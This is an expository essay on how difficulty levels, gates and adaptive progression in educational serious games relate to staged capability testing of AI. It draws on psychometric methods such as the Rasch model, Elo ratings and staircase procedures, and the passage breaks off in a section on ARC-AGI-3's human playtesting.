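# Difficulty levels in serious games as a model for testing AI capabilities in stages

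## Difficulty levels in educational games and in tests of AI

A serious game is built mainly to teach, train or assess people, and only secondarily to entertain them. Clark Abt gave the first formal definition in his 1970 book *Serious Games*. *Adaptive serious games assessment*, by Ifenthaler, Sahin and colleagues, traces the book to Abt's work on simulation games for learning skills. Serious games now include arithmetic puzzles for schoolchildren, movement exercises for stroke patients and competence checks for hospital nurses. Many have levels, which usually get harder as the player advances.

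People who test AI systems often arrange their tasks from easy to hard, like the levels of a game. They then read the result much as a parent reads a child's progress in a game. If a model passes level 3 and fails level 4, they take level 3 as roughly the limit of what it can do. This reading rests on assumptions that usually go unstated. Researchers in psychometrics, the science of measuring abilities, have long worked on the same problem in people, including how to measure the difficulty of a task and what to conclude from a pass or a failure. The question is how far the level structure of games, together with these methods, can be used to organise tests of AI.

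### Levels, ladders and gates

*Player Performance Estimation Through Adaptive Puzzle Levels Generation in Game-Based Assessment* (Husniah, Azzmi and colleagues, 2025) describes B-Block, a puzzle game for primary-school pupils who have already learned to add, subtract, multiply and divide whole numbers. Each puzzle shows a target number and three to five blocks that carry numbers and operations. The pupil merges two blocks at a time until one remains, which has to match the target. If the blocks hold a 2, a 3 and a multiplication by 4, and the target is 20, the pupil can reach it by adding 2 and 3 and then multiplying by 4. Multiplying 3 by 4 first gives 14. A pupil who makes that mistake loses a life and has to try again, and fails when no lives are left.

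Each of these puzzles is a level, a self-contained task with its own rule for success. The game calculates a difficulty score between 0 and 1 for each level from the number of blocks, the share of them that multiply or divide, and the size and spread of the numbers, using weights that experts chose. A difficulty ladder is a set of levels that someone has put in order, each meant to be harder than the one before. B-Block's scores reflect intended difficulty, because they come from a judgement about arithmetic that the designers made before any pupil played. Calibration is a separate step that estimates difficulty from the results of a reference group.

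A gate is a requirement that a player must meet before the next level opens. B-Block has no gate. A pupil who fails a puzzle gets another one, which is usually easier.

Ifenthaler, Sahin and colleagues studied a game with a strict gate, in which nurses at a health institution in Singapore play through a blood transfusion to show that they can still do one safely. It has seven stages, from drawing the patient's blood sample to monitoring the patient afterwards, and a nurse has to complete all seven in succession to count as competent. The stages follow the order of the procedure at the bedside rather than getting steadily harder. Over 19,213 recorded activities, the share that met the required standard was 31, 48, 66, 96, 50, 30 and 34 percent for stages 1 to 7, which makes stage 4 the easiest. Nurses could repeat activities as often as they liked, and everyone who played eventually completed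 the game. With unlimited retries, such a gate ensures that each nurse has gone through the correct steps at least once, but it does not sort the nurses by ability.

A game can order its levels by difficulty without requiring players to pass one before starting the next, or it can impose that requirement on levels that don't get harder. People who talk of "reaching level 4" tend to conflate the order of difficulty with the requirement to pass.

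### Why designers raise the difficulty gradually

Designers often use two ideas from psychology to explain why levels should get harder gradually. The older is the zone of proximal development, the gap between what a child can do alone and what the child can do with guidance. In *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age* (2017), a new translation of a text from the 1930s, the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky imagines two children whom a standard test puts at a mental age of seven. With leading questions, examples and demonstrations, one solves problems meant for children two years older, while the other gets only half a year ahead. Their zones differ sharply, although their test scores are identical. For Vygotsky, good teaching goes beyond what the child has already mastered and works within this zone.

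Game designers have turned Vygotsky's zone of proximal development into a rule of thumb that the next level should be a little harder than what the player can manage comfortably. Husniah and colleagues cite the zone as a basis for B-Block, but the game applies it fairly loosely. Vygotsky had in mind an adult who helps, whereas B-Block mostly makes the next puzzle easier when the player struggles.

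The other idea is flow, a state of complete absorption in an activity. In *Flow*, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi explains it with the example of Alex, a boy learning tennis. At first Alex only has to get the ball over the net, which is about right for a beginner, and he enjoys it. As he improves, the same exercise bores him. If he meets a much better player, he becomes anxious. Enjoyment lies in a channel between boredom and anxiety, where challenge and skill match. Practice keeps raising Alex's skill, so the challenge has to rise too. Csikszentmihalyi adds that enjoyment depends on the challenge and skill the player perceives, which may differ from the real ones.

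There is little evidence that flow has this effect in serious games. Perttula, Kiili and colleagues (2017), in *Flow experience in game based learning*, reviewed 19 studies with 1,775 participants and found mostly conceptual discussion and no robust evidence about the meaning of flow in such games. The studies also measured flow inconsistently. There is also some evidence against the simple version of the idea. *Is difficulty overrated?* builds on earlier findings that even moderate difficulty can put players off. It reports three experiments, with more than 20,000 play sessions of an online educational game, that examined whether choice, novelty and suspense might explain benefits that designers had credited to difficulty.

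Both ideas justify difficulty levels as a way to keep a person learning and willing to continue. Even if flow theory is right, this reason doesn't carry over to tests of AI, because a test doesn't need to keep a model interested, and levels that work well for learners may still measure ability poorly. Any case for testing AI in stages has to rest on other reasons.

### Fixed order, free choice and adaptive difficulty

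Serious games differ in who or what decides which level comes next, and many do not take the learner through a fixed sequence.

Some games have a fixed order of difficulty, which the designer decides in advance. The transfusion game has a fixed order with a gate. Husniah and colleagues mention a game without a gate, MentalMath, an adventure game for arithmetic practice. Its problems get harder as the child plays more levels, regardless of how well the child did on them.

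Under free choice, the player picks the level, which may help with learning. *Personalization through adaptivity or adaptability?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 217 studies of simulations in higher education, found that students learned more when the computer decided what help to give, but seemed to learn more when they controlled the move from task to task themselves. Letting people pick their own levels could help them learn but still make their ability hard to measure from the resulting record.

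In adaptive progression, the game chooses what comes next based on the player's results so far. *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Serious Games* (2026), a literature review, gathered 75 papers from 2020 to 2025, most often on rehabilitation and education. Its conclusions lean favourable, but a single author did all the screening, with no formal check for bias, and each game's own developers reported most of the results.

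B-Block adapts its difficulty to how the pupil performs. After a success, the difficulty goes up by a constant multiplied by the share of retries the pupil has left, so a pupil who solves a puzzle at the first attempt moves up further than one who needed several. After a failure it goes down, by more early in the game so that beginners can learn the controls.

Husniah and colleagues tested a game that adapts its difficulty to the player on 22 sixth-grade pupils at one Indonesian school, who played 1,379 levels in total. The average difficulty of the levels a pupil completed correlated at 0.73 with the pupil's score on a paper test taken earlier the same day. That is a fairly strong correlation for a half-hour game, but the estimate is imprecise with only 22 pupils. The game also seems to understate differences between pupils. Two who scored 0.28 and 0.48 on paper had average completed difficulties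 of 0.29 and 0.32. The gap between each level's difficulty and the game's estimate of the pupil was tiny, which the study takes as a sign of accuracy, but this is weak evidence because the game sets the difficulty from that estimate.

The three arrangements leave different records behind, and the same words can mean different things in each:

| Progression | Who decides what comes next | What a missing pass at a high level may mean |
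|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | The designer | The player failed it, or failed an earlier gate and never saw it |
| Free choice | The player | The player failed it, or never chose it |
| Adaptive | A rule applied to results so far | The player failed it, or the rule never offered it |

Under adaptive progression, even the number of levels passed is a poor measure of ability, because a weaker player gets easier levels and may pass as many as a stronger player who gets harder ones. The difficulty of the passed levels must also be considered, as in the B-Block study, but this helps only if the difficulty scores are sound.

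### Why evaluators of AI want stages

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, as distinct from what it tends to do. For example, a model may be able to write a working attack on a piece of software but refuse whenever a user asks for one. A capability evaluation measures the ability, while other tests cover the refusal. The test taker in a classroom is just the pupil, but in a capability evaluation it is the model together with its settings and its harness, which is the software around the model that sets its tools, its memory and how it acts in the test.

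One reason to test in stages is to save computing time and specialists' work. A model may finish an easy task in seconds, and a script can mark the answer. A hard task may tie up computers for days and need a specialist to judge the outcome. If a model fails the easy levels, the evaluator can put off the hard ones, and the savings add up when there are many models to test, each in several versions. But skipping level 5 after a failure at level 2 is safe only if a model that fails level 2 would also have failed level 5.

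Testing in stages can also give early warning. Suppose the worry is that a model could break into a company's network and steal its data without human help. If that task were the only test, every model would fail until one succeeded, so the test would give no warning before a model had the ability. Lower levels, such as finding a known flaw in a short program or breaking into a single poorly defended machine, would show progress earlier. A developer who saw successive models climb from level 1 to level 3 would have some time to prepare, but it would be hard to know how much, since the step from level 3 to level 4 could be much smaller for a model than the designers supposed.

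The remaining reason is saturation. A test saturates when the strongest systems all score close to the maximum, so its scores no longer distinguish them. Tests with tasks of uniform difficulty are especially prone to this, because models soon go from all failing nearly every task to all passing nearly every task, and the test is useful only in the short period between. Two models that both score zero on a very hard task may also differ greatly in ability, and a ladder of levels would show this if one passed two levels and the other four. A ladder also saturates once models pass its top level, but this should take longer, and until then there is usually a level close to each system's limit. Some evaluators have adopted the format of games itself, as in ARC-AGI-3, an AI test built as a series of games.

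### The inference from levels to capability

All three uses depend on the same inference. The levels are numbered from 1 to *n* in order of difficulty. If a test taker passes levels 1 to *k* and fails level *k* + 1, the evaluator concludes that the taker can do what the passed levels represent and cannot do what any higher level represents.

The two halves of that conclusion are not equally well supported. If a model fails level 4 of a ten-level ladder with a gate after each level, the evaluator has seen it pass three levels, so the claim about what it can do rests on three observations. The claim about what it cannot do covers levels 4 to 10 but rests on one observation, because the gate kept the model from attempting the last six. The evaluator infers that it would fail those six only from the order of the levels. A hospital that certifies a nurse relies mainly on the first kind of claim,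 while a developer who reports that a model is not yet capable of something dangerous relies on the second.

For the inference to go through, five things have to be true.

1. The levels stand in the same order for every taker. If level 5 is harder than level 4 for one taker, it has to be harder for all the others as well. Otherwise a taker could fail level 4 and still be able to pass level 5.

2. Difficulty measured on one group holds for another. The levels get their places on the ladder from the results of some reference group, which may consist entirely of people. The evaluator then applies those places to a taker from outside the group, for instance a model.

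3. The taker tested is the one the conclusion is about. A result belongs to one pupil on one day, or to one model with a certain harness and certain settings. The conclusion is usually about the pupil or the model in general, including later occasions and other conditions.

4. Passing shows the skill and failing shows its absence. A pass has to come from the skill that the designers built the level to call for, and not from luck or a shortcut. A failure has to come from the lack of that skill, and not from a confusing screen, a missing tool or a lack of effort.

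5. The levels correspond to something that matters outside the test. B-Block's puzzles stand in for arithmetic, and a ladder of hacking exercises stands in for attacks on real networks. A place on the ladder has to translate into what the taker could do there, since that is what a teacher or a safety team has to make decisions about.

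## How the difficulty of a level is measured

The simplest measure of a level's difficulty is the share of players who pass it. Game-based assessments mainly use this measure, according to *Data-driven Game Design* (Kim and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2020). A puzzle that 40 percent of players solve counts as harder than one that 80 percent solve.

The share of players who solve a level depends on who played it. Suppose 73 percent of a strong class solve a puzzle but only 27 percent of a weak class do. A designer would call the puzzle fairly easy after seeing only the strong class, but hard after seeing only the weak one. Comparisons between levels can mislead for the same reason when different people play them. If players must pass the early levels to reach the late ones, the weaker players may never try the late levels, so a late level can have a higher pass rate than an early one and still be harder.

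Kim and Ruipérez-Valiente measured puzzle difficulty in Shadowspect, a game in which players combine cubes, cylinders and other solids to match a set of silhouettes. They calculated four figures for each puzzle: the time players spent per correct solution, the number of actions per correct solution, the percentage of wrong submissions, and the percentage of players who started the puzzle but never solved it. They converted each figure into standard deviations above or below the average puzzle, added the four, and rescaled the sums so that the hardest puzzle scored 1. The designer had expected two puzzles, "Warm up" and "Sugar Cones", to be of medium difficulty, but they turned out to be much easier, and the team decided to move them.

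That is a good reason to collect play data before fixing the order of the levels. But all four figures depend on who played, and so does their sum. The players were 32 adults paid through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The team used their results to estimate that an average student would finish about 12 puzzles in one hour and 15 in two. Schoolchildren might well be slower, or find different puzzles hard. The sum also gives time and actions the same weight as failure, so a long but straightforward puzzle can be rated difficult.

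### Separating the player from the level

Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from psychometrics, deals with the problem by giving takers and tasks separate numbers on a common scale. The simplest member of the family is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It gives the chance that a taker of ability θ (theta) passes a task of difficulty β (beta):

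P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters. When they are equal, the chance is one half. For a taker at θ = 0 and a level at β = 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e), which is 1 / 3.72 or 0.27. These are the chances for five levels and three takers:

| Difficulty of the level (β) | Taker at θ = −1 | Taker at θ = 0 | Taker at θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
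| −1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

The two classes from the earlier example fit this table if all the strong pupils are at θ = 1, all the weak ones are at θ = −1, and the puzzle is at β = 0. If both classes also try a puzzle at β = 1, the strong class passes it 50 percent of the time and the weak class 12 percent. The odds, meaning the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing, fall from 2.72 on the easier puzzle to 1 on the harder one in the strong class, and from 0.37 to 0.14 in the weak class. In both classes the odds shrink by a factor of e, or about 2.72, which corresponds to a gap of 1 on the scale. The designer would therefore find the same gap between the puzzles with either class, even though the classes' pass rates differ widely.

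In calibration with the Rasch model, a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed passes and failures most probable. The resulting scale has no natural zero, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change any of the chances of passing. Someone has to choose the zero point, for instance by setting the average difficulty to 0.

This holds only if the Rasch model fits the data. The model assumes that the levels have the same order of difficulty for every taker, which is the first of the five assumptions needed to infer capability from levels. A poor fit can reveal that this assumption is false, but fitting the model to data doesn't make it true.

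A slightly richer version, the two-parameter model, already gives it up. It adds a discrimination parameter *a* for each task, which multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − β))

Discrimination is how sharply a task separates takers just below its difficulty from takers just above it. For example, task A might have β = 0 and *a* = 2, and task B β = 0.5 and *a* = 0.5. B has the higher difficulty, and a taker at θ = 1 does find it harder, with a 0.56 chance of success against 0.88 on A. But a taker at θ = −1 has a 0.32 chance on B and only 0.12 on A. A multiple-choice question that allows lucky guesses might behave like B. When two tasks differ in discrimination, no single order of difficulty may hold for all takers, as with A and B.

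### Choosing the next task

With a rough estimate of the taker's ability, a test can skip tasks that are far too easy or too hard. A pass provides very little information if the taker was almost certain to pass. In the Rasch model, the information from one task, a measure of how much it narrows down the taker's ability, equals P(1 − P), where P is the chance of success. It peaks at 0.25 when P is 50 percent and falls to 0.19 at 75 percent and 0.09 at 90 percent. The two-parameter model also multiplies this quantity by *a* squared, so sharply discriminating tasks provide much more information.

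Information adds up over tasks, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. To reduce the standard error to 0.3, an evaluator needs about 45 tasks that the taker has a 50 percent chance of solving, 60 tasks at 75 percent, or 124 tasks at 90 percent. A ladder with only one task at each of five levels therefore gives a very imprecise estimate of a taker's ability.

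Computerized adaptive testing chooses each task based on the current estimate of the taker's ability. It starts with a bank of calibrated tasks and an initial estimate, usually the population average. The computer picks the most informative task for that estimate, which under the Rasch model is the one whose difficulty is closest to the estimated ability. After each answer, it updates the estimate and picks the next task the same way, until the standard error is small enough or the taker has reached a maximum number of tasks.

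Suppose the computer first assumes that abilities follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The first task has a difficulty of 0, and the taker passes. The most probable ability is now 0.40, so the next task has a difficulty of 0.40. The taker fails it, and the estimate drops to 0.07. A pass on a task at 0.07 raises it to 0.35. The changes in the estimate get smaller as results accumulate. An adaptive test can be as accurate as a fixed one in less time, but only if the difficulties in the task bank are right for this taker and the taker's ability does not change during the test.

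Sometimes the evaluator only wants to know whether a taker meets a standard. The sequential probability ratio test compares the hypotheses that the taker is and isn't competent, and stops once the results clearly favour one of them. Ifenthaler and colleagues added such a test to their blood transfusion game for nurses. In one of the settings they describe, a competent nurse gets 85 percent of tasks right and a nurse who is not yet competent gets 40 percent. A correct answer then multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.85/0.40, or about 2.1, and a wrong answer multiplies it by 0.15/0.60, or 0.25. The computer declares the nurse competent once the ratio exceeds 39, and not competent once it falls below 1/39. They chose these limits to keep the error rate at 2.5 percent in each direction. A nurse who gets the first five tasks right is therefore declared competent, and one who gets the first three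 wrong is declared not competent.

The sequential test needed only about six activities on average, but its result differed from the game's in 6,770 of 16,084 cases, or 42 percent. Ifenthaler and colleagues suspect that the game's scoring was too generous, but their figures for the separate stages suggest the opposite. At stage 1, the sequential test rated 84 percent of activities as competent, while only 31 percent met the game's standard. At stage 4, the easiest, it left 99 percent undecided, probably because that stage offers at most three points and the ratio can't reach 39 in so few steps. The calculation also treats all tasks as equally hard, so a nurse can do well on simple steps, fail a crucial one, and still be rated competent.

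### Staircases and ladders

Researchers in psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to perception, use a simpler method called a staircase procedure, which doesn't require a calibrated bank. The next trial gets harder after a success and easier after a failure. In a hearing test, for example, the tone gets quieter each time the listener detects it and louder each time the listener misses it.

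*Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics* (Levitt, 1971) explains why a procedure that makes a tone one step quieter after each success and one step louder after each failure settles around the loudness that the listener detects 50 percent of the time. If the listener detects the tone more than half the time, it gets quieter more often than it gets louder, so the level drifts down. If the listener detects it less than half the time, the level drifts back up.

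When a listener has to say which of two intervals contained a tone, guessing alone gives 50 percent correct, so a higher target is needed. A common method is to make the tone quieter only after two successes in a row, and louder after any failure. The volume then settles at the level where the listener has a 50 percent chance of two successes in a row. If *p* is the chance of success on one trial, then p² = 0.5, and *p* is 70.7 percent. Requiring three successes in a row raises this to 79.4 percent, since p³ = 0.5. Which percentage counts as the threshold is a matter of convention. *Psychophysical measurements in children* gives 75 percent correct as the usual choice for tasks with two alternatives.

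The experimenter calculates the result from reversals, the points at which the level changes direction. Levitt recommends continuing until there are at least six or eight and then averaging the peaks and valleys. In a version where the steps shrink as the test proceeds, a first step of twice the ideal size makes the test about 25 percent less efficient, but one of half the ideal size makes it almost useless, so it is better to start with a step that is too large than too small. The method requires the chance of success to rise steadily with the strength of the stimulus, but the experimenter doesn't have to know the exact shape of the curve. People can work out the rule and adjust their answers to it, so Levitt suggests running two staircases at once and switching between them at random.

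Some games use a staircase procedure, which makes the task harder as long as the player answers correctly. One is DIESEL-X, a tablet game that screens five-year-olds in Flanders for a high risk of dyslexia, partly by testing their hearing. The child controls a robot dog that chases three cats. Each cat makes a tone, and the child taps the cat whose tone wavers in pitch. As long as the child is right, the wavering becomes fainter. Researchers had earlier given preschoolers such hearing tasks as plain tests, which often took more than an hour. Children at high risk did worse as a group, but their attention flagged, and the results varied too much to say anything reliable about an individual child. The designers of DIESEL-X hoped a game would hold the children's attention for longer.

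Turning a test into a game can change what it measures. In *Effects of gamification on performance and subjective listening*, 34 adults with normal hearing took an adaptive test of listening against competing sounds, once in its traditional form and once as a spaceship race. Their thresholds were better in the race. Their hearing presumably had not changed, so the threshold seems to depend on the test conditions as well as the person.

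DIESEL-X also has levels in the ordinary sense. Each of its three mini-games has four, which every child plays in the same order. The levels of the chase change the scenery and advance the story, while the staircase controls how faint the wavering is. A staircase is a rule for moving up and down between difficulties, whereas a ladder only puts tasks in order. A test on a gated ladder typically ends at the first failure, after one result per level, and yields the number of the last level passed. A staircase continues after failures, returns to the same few difficulties many times, and yields the difficulty at which the test taker succeeds with a particular frequency.

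The method of limits in psychophysics is a close counterpart to the gated ladder. The experimenter starts with an easy stimulus, makes it harder in equal steps until the first failure, and takes the midpoint of the last two levels as the threshold. Apart from the midpoint, this is the same reasoning as "passed level 3, failed level 4". Levitt considers the method useful for a rapid estimate, but notes that most of the trials lie far from the threshold, where they provide little information, and that the estimate can be substantially biased, depending on the step size and starting level.

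The Rasch model shows how large these errors can be. Take the five levels from the table, with difficulties from −2 to 2, and a taker at θ = 0 who gets one attempt at each level and stops at the first failure. The taker has an even chance on level 3, so one would hope for a result of about 2 or 3. The actual chances are:

| Last level passed | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
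| Chance | 12% | 24% | 32% | 24% | 8% | 1% |

When a single failure ends the test, takers of the same ability would often finish two levels apart. Results also tend to be too low, because each easy level adds another chance to make a mistake that ends the test. It would help to set several tasks at each level and allow an occasional failure, or to let takers continue after failing.

### How Math Garden rates children and tasks

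Math Garden is a Dutch website where primary-school children practise arithmetic through short games. After every answer, it updates its estimates of the child's ability and the task's difficulty, using a method that Klinkenberg and colleagues (2011) presented in *Computer adaptive practice of Maths ability using a new item response model*. Math Garden now belongs to a family of sites called Prowise Learn. Vermeiren, Kruis and colleagues (2025) reported in *Psychometrics of an Elo-based large-scale online learning system* that Prowise Learn had 65 games, around 160,000 tasks, 40,000 players a week and a million answers a day.

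Klinkenberg and colleagues adapted the Elo system from chess for Math Garden because ordinary adaptive testing would not work there. Nobody can calibrate 160,000 tasks in advance, and the children's abilities change as they learn. In the Elo system, every player has a rating. The winner of a game takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was a surprise. Math Garden treats an answer as a game between the child and the task. A child who does better than expected gains points and the task loses some, so the task now counts as easier.

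Nyamsuren, van der Maas and Maurer (2018), in *Set-theoretical and Combinatorial Instruments for Problem Space Analysis in Adaptive Serious Games*, give the formulas. The computer first chooses a target chance of success *P*, and then looks for the task whose difficulty lies closest to

β = θ + ln((1 − P) / P)

This is the Rasch formula solved for difficulty. For a target of 75 percent, the logarithm is ln(0.25/0.75), or −1.10, so a child at θ = 1.0 gets a task at about −0.10. The target varies randomly around 75 percent, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and stays between 50 and 100, so two children with the same rating can get quite different tasks. At a target of 65 percent, a child at θ = 1.0 would get a task at 0.38, and at 85 percent, one at −0.73.

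Then the child answers, and the computer scores both accuracy and speed. In the original rule, the score is the fraction of the time limit that remains, positive for a right answer and negative for a wrong one. With a limit of 20 seconds, a right answer after 8 seconds scores 0.6 and a wrong one −0.6. A child who doesn't know the answer does best to wait, because the penalty for a wrong answer falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as time runs out.

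The third step compares this score with the score expected from the child's rating. For a child rated 1.0 and a task rated −0.10, the expected score is 0.34. The child's new rating is the old one plus *K* times the difference between the actual and expected scores, where *K* is a constant that sets how fast ratings move. With *K* at 0.2, a right answer after 8 seconds raises the rating from 1.0 to 1.05, and a wrong answer after 8 seconds lowers it to 0.81. A right answer after 18 seconds scores only 0.1, so it also lowers the rating, to 0.95. The task's rating moves in the opposite direction, with its own *K*.

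A selection rule can only choose from the tasks that exist. Nyamsuren and colleagues point out that children can get stuck where the ratings leave a large gap between easier and harder tasks, and they recommend spreading tasks evenly along the scale. They also suggest testing whether two tasks differ in difficulty by taking a player with a 50 percent chance of success on one and calculating how far that player's chance on the other is from 50 percent. If task B is rated 0.2 above task A, a player with an even chance on A has a 45 percent chance on B, so the tasks barely differ in difficulty. If the gap is 3, the chance on B is 5 percent. Numbering levels 1 to 5 doesn't show how large the gaps between them are.

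### An easier task for learning than for measuring

Math Garden's target success rate of 75 percent is a compromise. Tasks with a 50 percent chance of success measure ability best, but Vermeiren and colleagues consider that rate too low to keep learners motivated. Children can choose between three settings, with success rates of 90, 75 and 60 percent. By the Rasch formula, a task on the easy setting yields 0.09 units of information, against 0.24 on the difficult one, so answers from a child who prefers easy tasks provide far less information about ability. Math Garden uses response times partly to make up for this loss. *Enhancing measurement in adaptive learning systems* notes that even with a million answers a day, the data on one child at one moment are limited.

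It is unclear whether adapting the difficulty makes children learn more. Vermeiren and colleagues describe the benefit for motivation as something people believe, and they test the accuracy of the ratings, not how much the children learn. The recent reviews don't settle the question either. The one on games leaned favourable on weak evidence, and the one on simulations seemed to favour letting students choose their next task. The case for 50 percent as the best success rate for measurement is much firmer because it follows from the model, so an evaluator who has no learner to encourage can use it.

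### Retries, gaps, response times and drift

Conventional tests give everyone the same questions, one attempt at each, and the same amount of time. In a game, all of these can vary. Walsh (2020), in *Scoring games fairly*, studied the consequences using data from MangaHigh, a website of mathematics games that more than a million children were using at the time.

Scoring a level that allows retries requires deciding which attempt should count. Walsh compared the average score, an average weighted towards recent attempts, the highest score and the latest score, and found that the choice was central to the grade a child received. A child who scores 40, 60 and 80 on three attempts has an average of 60 and a high score of 80, and both are accurate. The games became easier with each further attempt, but counting only the first would not solve the problem, because first attempts looked unreliable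 and showed signs of guessing.

Retries can also make a level look easier than it is. A player with a 27 percent chance of passing on each attempt has a 79 percent chance of passing at least once in five attempts, even without learning anything. A designer who records only whether players eventually passed will therefore underestimate the difficulty, and the error grows as players make more attempts.

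Walsh also found large amounts of missing data, which had a complex relationship to ability. If children skipped levels at random, the main effect would be fewer results. But weaker players may avoid hard levels, which would make those levels look easier than they are. Suppose half the players are at θ = 1 and half at θ = −1. If everyone plays a level at β = 0, 50 percent will pass. If only the stronger half tries a level at β = 1, 50 percent of them will also pass, so the two levels will seem equally hard. If everyone had tried the harder level, 31 percent would have passed. Calibration with the Rasch model can correct for this when the same players' results on other levels show how strong they are. It doesn't show whether a child skipped a level out of boredom or because it looked impossible.

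Response time can help to identify attempts that shouldn't count, such as those of a child who is only browsing, has given up or has wandered off. It is harder to use as a measure of ability. Walsh found no simple linear relationship between time and ability, and very short times could be misleading. In Math Garden, stronger children spent less time on their wrong answers than weaker children did. The game's original scoring rule had implied the reverse, because stronger children would think harder when unsure. Vermeiren and colleagues suggest that strong children's wrong answers are often careless mistakes.

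Schools had also complained about the rule, because pupils disliked the heavy penalty for quick mistakes. A child who gave a wrong answer after 8 of the 20 seconds lost 12 of the coins that the site gives as rewards. In 2019 the developers introduced a fixed penalty, usually a tenth of the maximum reward, so a child now loses 2 coins for the same mistake. Vermeiren and colleagues compared a million answers under each rule and found no sign that the change had led to more fast guessing, since the distribution of response times for wrong answers had stayed the same. The new model also fitted the data better.

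Drift was a more serious problem for measuring difficulty. In one game on the site, the average rating of the tasks fell from 5 to −4 within two years because the children had learned, even though the tasks had not changed. Each time children beat expectations, they took points from the tasks, just as a chess player takes points from an opponent. Since the Rasch scale has no fixed zero, the ratings of all the tasks could fall together.

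The ratings of all the tasks sank together, so comparisons between tasks at any one moment remained valid, but comparisons over time became meaningless. In an example that Vermeiren and colleagues plot, one child's rating sank along with the task ratings, so the child seemed to be getting worse. Children who returned after a long break still had their old ratings, but tasks with matching ratings were now much harder, so the computer gave them tasks that were too difficult.

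The developers addressed this in 2011 by updating tasks in pairs. Ratings now change only when a child does better than expected on one task and worse than expected on the task just before or after it in the same session. The computer averages the two changes, then lowers one task's rating and raises the other's by that amount. If the ordinary rule would have lowered task A by 0.004 and raised task B by 0.002, A falls and B rises by 0.003. The average rating of all tasks therefore stays the same. Only about 35 percent of answers lead to an update, but the site receives a million answers a day and can do without the rest.

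Because the average task rating is fixed, Vermeiren and colleagues can read a rise in a child's rating as learning, provided the tasks as a whole have stayed equally hard. If answers to some tasks began to circulate among the children, those tasks would become easier, and the ratings of the others would have to rise to keep the average constant. Researchers therefore can't tell from a fixed average whether the scale still measures the same skill.

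*K* controls how quickly ratings change. If it is too small, a rating takes a long time to catch up with a child who has improved, but if it is too large, the rating jumps around after every lucky or unlucky answer. Originally, *K* depended on how much the child had played. It shrank over the first 40 answers and grew again during a break, reaching its maximum after 30 days away. But a child whose starting rating was badly wrong could still be far from the right one after 40 answers, and one who practised elsewhere for two days could improve without *K* growing much. Under the newer rule, *K* stays small as long as the child's scores alternate between above and below expectation, and grows when they stay above or stay below, so that the rating changes faster. This happens whether the child has learned something or an older brother is answering instead.

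## ARC-AGI-3, a test of AI built as a series of games

ARC-AGI-3 is the closest existing example of a game ladder for testing AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of general intelligence, released it in March 2026 and described it in the paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It consists of 135 puzzle games, each with its own levels. The games have no instructions, so players have to experiment to learn what the controls do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning. The foundation wants to measure how efficiently a test taker learns something new. AI scores rose from under 1 percent at the launch to 100 percent in one setup by November.

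### How the games work

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. On each turn the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell, and then sees what has changed. Nothing happens between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and rely only on very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and that one thing can be inside another. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes a game called ls20, in which the player moves around a map and has to put a symbol through several transformations before bringing it to a matching object.

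Every game has at least six levels. The 25 public games have between six and ten each, 183 in all. A player has to complete each level to see the next and can't return to an earlier one, but may restart the current level. For an AI, a restart counts as an action, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains, and the score depends on the number of actions.

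The first level is a deliberately easy tutorial that shows the player how the game responds, in place of written instructions. Random play has a 1 in 355 chance of winning the first level of ls20, which the developers accept. Beyond the tutorial, they wanted no wins in a million random steps, after the 2025 preview showed that random search could beat some of their games.

### Combining mechanics instead of enlarging the puzzle

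The obvious way to make a level harder is to make the puzzle bigger. *Agentick* (2026), a set of 37 tasks for AI agents, does this with larger grids, more doors and keys, and more or faster obstacles. The average success rate of four agents falls from 55 percent on the easy setting to 33, 22 and 17 percent on the next three, and each agent's own rate falls in the same order. *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) has 474 games at five levels of difficulty, which differ mainly in how many possibilities the player has to search. Levels like these are easy to produce because a program can generate them.

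Each ARC-AGI-3 game must have several mechanics, or rules for how the game responds to the player. The developers want the difficulty to come from combining what the player learned on earlier levels, and they call a game with a single mechanic that only grows an "anti-pattern".

The ARC-AGI-3 paper gives little argument for making later levels harder by adding new rules rather than more obstacles, but the choice follows from what the test is meant to measure. Suppose a game's only rule is that a block can pass through walls of its own colour. Level 1 has one wall and level 6 has twenty. A player who has understood level 1 has nothing left to discover, so the later levels test how well the player can plan a long route. If level 3 instead adds a tile that changes the block's colour, and level 4 can only be won by changing colour twice in the right order, each level tests whether the player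 has learned something.

Combining mechanics also helps justify the order of the levels. If level 5 requires the rules from levels 2 and 3, a player who never grasped the rule from level 2 should also fail level 5. This partly supports the assumption that the levels have the same order of difficulty for every player. However, a player who understands every rule may still fail level 4 because it requires an unusually long plan, even if they could have managed level 5. The test can't reveal this because players must complete level 4 to reach level 5.

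### What happened when people played

The foundation tried out candidate games on members of the public at a testing centre in San Francisco. Participants came for 90 minutes and received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game and a soft limit of 20 minutes. About ten people played each game, and none had seen it before.

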